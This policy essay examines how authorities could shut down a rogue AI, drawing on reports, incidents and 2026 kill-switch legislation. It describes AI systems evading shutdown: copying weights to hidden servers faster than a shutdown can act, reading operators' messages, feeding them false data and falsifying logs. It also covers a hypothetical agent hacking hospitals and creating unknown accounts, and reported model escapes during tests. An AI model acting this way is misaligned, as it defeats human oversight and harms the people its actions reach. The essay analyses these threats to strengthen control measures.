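Colgan, Bradley and colleagues point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026), a report from Brown University, that running a model takes far less computing power than training it. A model can therefore run at sites that are smaller, more numerous and harder to notice than those that could train it.

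Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips, and running one copy takes eight chips, which can fit in a single server. The training site could run 12,500 copies, and one copy would need only 0.008 percent of its hardware. In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that authorities would find it hard to shut down rogue AIs running on hidden clusters of computers.

An AI could also require a much more complete cut than a population does. Egypt's government removed 94 percent of the country's prefixes, which was enough to take nearly everyone offline. But suppose an AI has copies at 20 sites, and authorities have a 94 percent chance of stopping each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of stopping all 20 is

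0.94^20 ≈ 29 percent.

Authorities would need to succeed at each site about 99.7 percent of the time to have a 94 percent chance of stopping every copy of the AI system. Any surviving copy might be able to make more.

A capable AI could also prepare for the shutdown or interfere with it. It might read its operators' messages about shutting it down, or send them false data so that they saw no reason to do so. Egypt's internet users, by contrast, had no access to the providers' routers, and most did not know that a cut was coming. Botnet operators also adapt, but they are people who need time to rebuild. AI tools can already cut parts of that work to minutes, however.

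The argument that an AI could survive a shutdown by copying itself elsewhere also has weaknesses. Before anyone intervened, the AI would have to get its weights past the security of a company that guards them closely, then find suitable chips and rent or hijack them without attracting attention. Whoever pays for the electricity might notice a server that is suddenly busy all day. A few copies on those servers would also have much less computing power than the original system, so they could do less at once.

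The incidents of summer 2026 are evidence for only part of this chain. Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages* reports that OpenAI's models used a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet during a test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found three cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies after a contractor mistakenly gave them an internet connection. Lieu calls these incidents warning shots. They show that models can break into other people's computers, but he does not describe any model copying its weights to one. Vermeer told Hall that local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far.

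A lot therefore depends on timing. A shutdown can work if

detection time + decision time + execution time < copying time + restart time.

Colgan and colleagues warn that a power cut is unlikely to work against an AI that can set itself up elsewhere before anyone detects it and issues an order. Even an order as fast as the one in June would be too late if the AI began a 13-minute copy when the letter arrived and already had a server waiting. Companies could improve their chances by increasing the time the AI needs to copy itself, for example by limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. At a tenth of the speed, the same copy would take more than two hours.

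Gruetzemacher divides loss-of-control incidents into those where regaining control is "extremely costly" and those where it is "impossible". An AI with copies in a few known buildings would probably be in the first group. For the second group, Gruetzemacher recommends investing immediately in resilience, so that an AI would have fewer systems to attack.

### How an AI compares with earlier targets

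The first four rows describe earlier targets. The last two give estimates for an AI before and after it has copied itself.

| Target | Who holds the switch | How many must act | Does the target adapt? | Do copies survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt's internet access, 2011 | Internet providers, Telecom Egypt | A handful of companies | A few users found other connections | Not relevant; computers kept running offline |
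| Centrally run botnet, such as Emotet | Hosting companies, registries, police | Authorities in several countries | Yes, within days to months | Yes; operators keep the code |
| Peer-to-peer botnet, such as Sality | No single party; defenders alter the bots' peer lists | A few companies and police forces | Yes, but Sality's operator could not easily update it | Yes, on infected computers |
| Bulletproof host, such as McColo | Carriers, data centers, police | Two carriers for McColo, often more | Yes, within days or weeks | Yes, unless police seize the servers |
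| AI only on machines its developer controls | Developer or cloud provider | One or two companies | Possibly, if it has warning | Not as running copies; the developer keeps the weights |
| AI with copies on other companies' machines | The operator of each data center | Unknown, perhaps dozens | Probably, and faster than people can | Yes, if authorities miss one |

The hopeful argument fits the fifth row well, and the June order belongs in that row. The last row combines the worst features of the earlier cases, because the AI would be as hard to find as a bulletproof host's real customers and could have as many spare copies as a botnet. Unlike a botnet or a booter, though, it would depend on fairly rare hardware. How much that helps depends on how many suitable servers there are and whether anyone keeps track of them.

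### Six steps, ending with the power supply

Cutting the electricity is often suggested as the last resort. Colgan and colleagues rank it last of six responses, each to be used when the earlier ones have failed.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or the company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its login details | Developer, cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
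| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the data center | Data center operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or is compromised |
| 5. Force other companies to disconnect it | Carriers, exchange points, the data center's landlord | The AI may have many network paths, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
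| 6. Cut off grid electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Test results suggest that the first two steps can fail. AI agents may be able to avoid monitoring, and some have obtained login details and accounts that their operators did not know about. McColo illustrates the problem with the fifth step, because it briefly found a third carrier after two had cut it off.

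Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous AI on identifiable hardware. Officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a catastrophe, but they would probably try to follow the law in a smaller emergency.

In their example, a medium-sized company has adapted an AI agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data-center space. The company licensed the underlying model from its developer, who has no control over the adapted agent or its servers, so the third step fails. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new accounts for itself under the company's name, so nobody has a full list to cancel. It also starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees and shows the company false logs in which nothing looks wrong.

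The first five steps could all fail through bad luck, but Colgan and colleagues note that a hostile AI would try to make them fail. It could deceive or threaten the people who would order the shutdown, or take over the computers that would carry it out. It is therefore not very reassuring that a complete failure would require several things to go wrong.

### Why cutting the power is a weak backstop

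A data center is designed to survive a power failure. Batteries take over immediately, and generators can then keep the servers running on stored fuel. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power.

A cooperative operator could switch off the servers directly, so officials would mainly need to cut the grid connection when the people in the building would not or could not act. In that case, nobody inside would stop the backup generators. Police could block fuel deliveries or enter the building, but both would take time, and entry would need legal authority.

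According to Colgan and colleagues, neither federal nor state officials could quickly and legally cut off an AI's electricity. If the companies refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court to force a shutdown. India, by contrast, has a written procedure for internet shutdowns.

A court order for specific servers would be more precise than a power cut. The Dutch seizure of WorkTitans' servers apparently spared its landlord's other customers, but it came almost a year after the sanctions that gave investigators grounds for the case. A court could surely act faster in an emergency, but it would need evidence of which servers were running the AI and where they were. In the example of the adapted agent, that evidence would come mainly from logs that the AI has falsified.

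Colgan and colleagues also argue that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and contain too little about how to do it. They diagnose the problem but don't propose a procedure themselves. Their report covers only the United States, so it doesn't address what would happen if an agent moved to servers in another country.

### Choosing the right kind of shutdown

In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology start with the incident and look for the least disruptive way to stop it. Every layer of the technology offers narrow and broad options. For example, an operator can block one internet address or a large group of them, and can disconnect one chip or a whole data center.

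If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer can cancel the criminal's account or block their address. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require companies to coordinate several broader measures at once. Feldgoise and colleagues think the greater disruption may be justified in that case.

Before giving an order, officials would have to find out where the incident is coming from, which measure or combination of measures would stop it with the least disruption, who controls those measures and how to reach them. The person with technical control might not be the AI's developer or owner. Officials would also need a way to check that the order had worked.

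Cutting off only some users usually requires someone to have built the means in advance. In June, the Commerce Department wanted to exclude foreigners, but Anthropic's only reliable switch turned the models off for everyone. If the company had been able to verify nationality, the same order would have left American customers connected. Iran had a similar problem in January 2026, when it cut off its own officials.

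Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School argues in Hall's article that a kill switch is useless unless companies have decided beforehand how they will respond. Axios notes that very capable systems can't be shut off at a single point because they run across many machines. This is less of an obstacle if one company controls all the machines and has practised shutting them down together.

The approach works best for small incidents, in which officials have time to answer all these questions. If an AI could copy itself in minutes, officials might have to choose a broad measure before they knew where it was running, and accept the damage to other users.

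### The law in December 2026

None of the main American proposals for AI kill switches had become law by early December 2026. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required a kill switch. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the summer's incidents and growing public alarm led Newsom to revive the idea.

California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom signed on September 18, told a state agency to recommend changes to the law by November 16. These were to include a kill switch for frontier models, with independent organisations testing the switch on an ongoing basis. The order itself does not require anyone to build one.

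The agency's report recommends that companies develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and that the state have the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the state would use this power if a company refused to contain its own system. The agency's report also recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on "real shutdown authority".

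In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says that developers of the most powerful systems would have to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the main terms:

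- The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year from being offered to others.
- Companies would have to report covered incidents within 15 days.
- The department would consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials before ordering a slowdown or shutdown.
- The maximum daily fine would be $2 million, rising to $20 million for a company that ignored an emergency order.

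At the higher rate, a company would lose $500 million in 25 days. The bill was still in committee in late November, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Feldgoise and colleagues link to two other proposals, a Senate bill and one from Representative Tom Kean.

The Lieu and Moran bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill appeared. The bill excludes incidents in structured testing, and the breach began during a test. It also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and the breach involved an unreleased model. A newly released system might also be exempt because it would have no revenue from the previous year, unless regulators counted it together with earlier versions.

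The bill would not help much with the Brown University example either. The developer in that example has no control over the adapted agent, so requiring developers to maintain a switch would not stop it. The bill does address the third step on the ladder, in which a developer shuts down its own model, and this is probably the most useful step to secure first.

Hale (2026) reported on September 14, in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, that the UK government has rejected calls for a kill switch. The quotation in the article's headline refers to superintelligent systems "created in the US", which suggests a worry that restrictions in Britain alone would achieve little. That is a fair argument against Britain slowing its own AI development, but a weaker one against emergency powers over British data centers, because an AI built in America could also run in Britain,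 where American officials could not order a shutdown.

### Who decides, and the risk of abuse

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objects that lawmakers want kill switches without making clear who would trigger them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The federal bill does name a department and set thresholds for which systems it covers, but the conditions for using the power look less clear. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) summarises the bill's "loss-of-control scenario" as a risky action that the developer did not intend. Ordinary software faults could fit that description, so a lot would depend on how regulators defined "risky".

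Officials could also use the power for the wrong reasons. After the June order, R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asked whether the government now had a kill switch it could use on American AI companies whenever someone found a vulnerability. All software has vulnerabilities, so officials with such a power would always have an excuse to intervene. India's internet shutdowns support this worry, since officials there came to use a supposedly rare measure for routine policing.

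Supporters of legislation can reply that the government has already switched off two models without a kill-switch law. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein as arguing that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that the government did not publish the June order. Rozenshtein considers the order's legal basis plausible, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog expresses doubt that giving someone access to a model counts as releasing controlled technology. Anthropic did not challenge the order, so no court decided the question.

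A law could therefore limit a power that officials already use by requiring them to publish each order, set an expiry date and allow a quick appeal. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, calls the government's existing tools blunt and argues for proportionate remedies based on a standard process for evaluating security risks. This proposal is good but incomplete, because India's experience suggests that written limits help only if courts enforce them.

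A kill switch could itself be dangerous. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) objects to forcing companies to build one. An attacker might, for example, take control of the switch and turn off systems that hospitals or utilities rely on. The security company Sekoia needed only seven dollars to gain control of the PlugX malware's self-delete command. Developers would protect a kill switch far better than that, but it would also be a much more attractive target. Requiring several people to approve each shutdown would make the switch safer but shutdowns slower.

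Leaving the decision to companies could delay a shutdown. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, argues that a developer who spotted a serious problem in a competitor's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and convince them. It also says the government has no infrastructure for stopping several companies at once. The June order doesn't contradict this, since it went to a single company.

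Vermeer told Hall that companies also have little incentive to use a kill switch, because a shutdown would lose them business and help their competitors. A company is therefore likely to wait too long before switching off its own AI. Governments may switch off AI too readily if the officials who decide don't bear the losses. India's home departments order internet shutdowns often and don't pay for the losses these cause.
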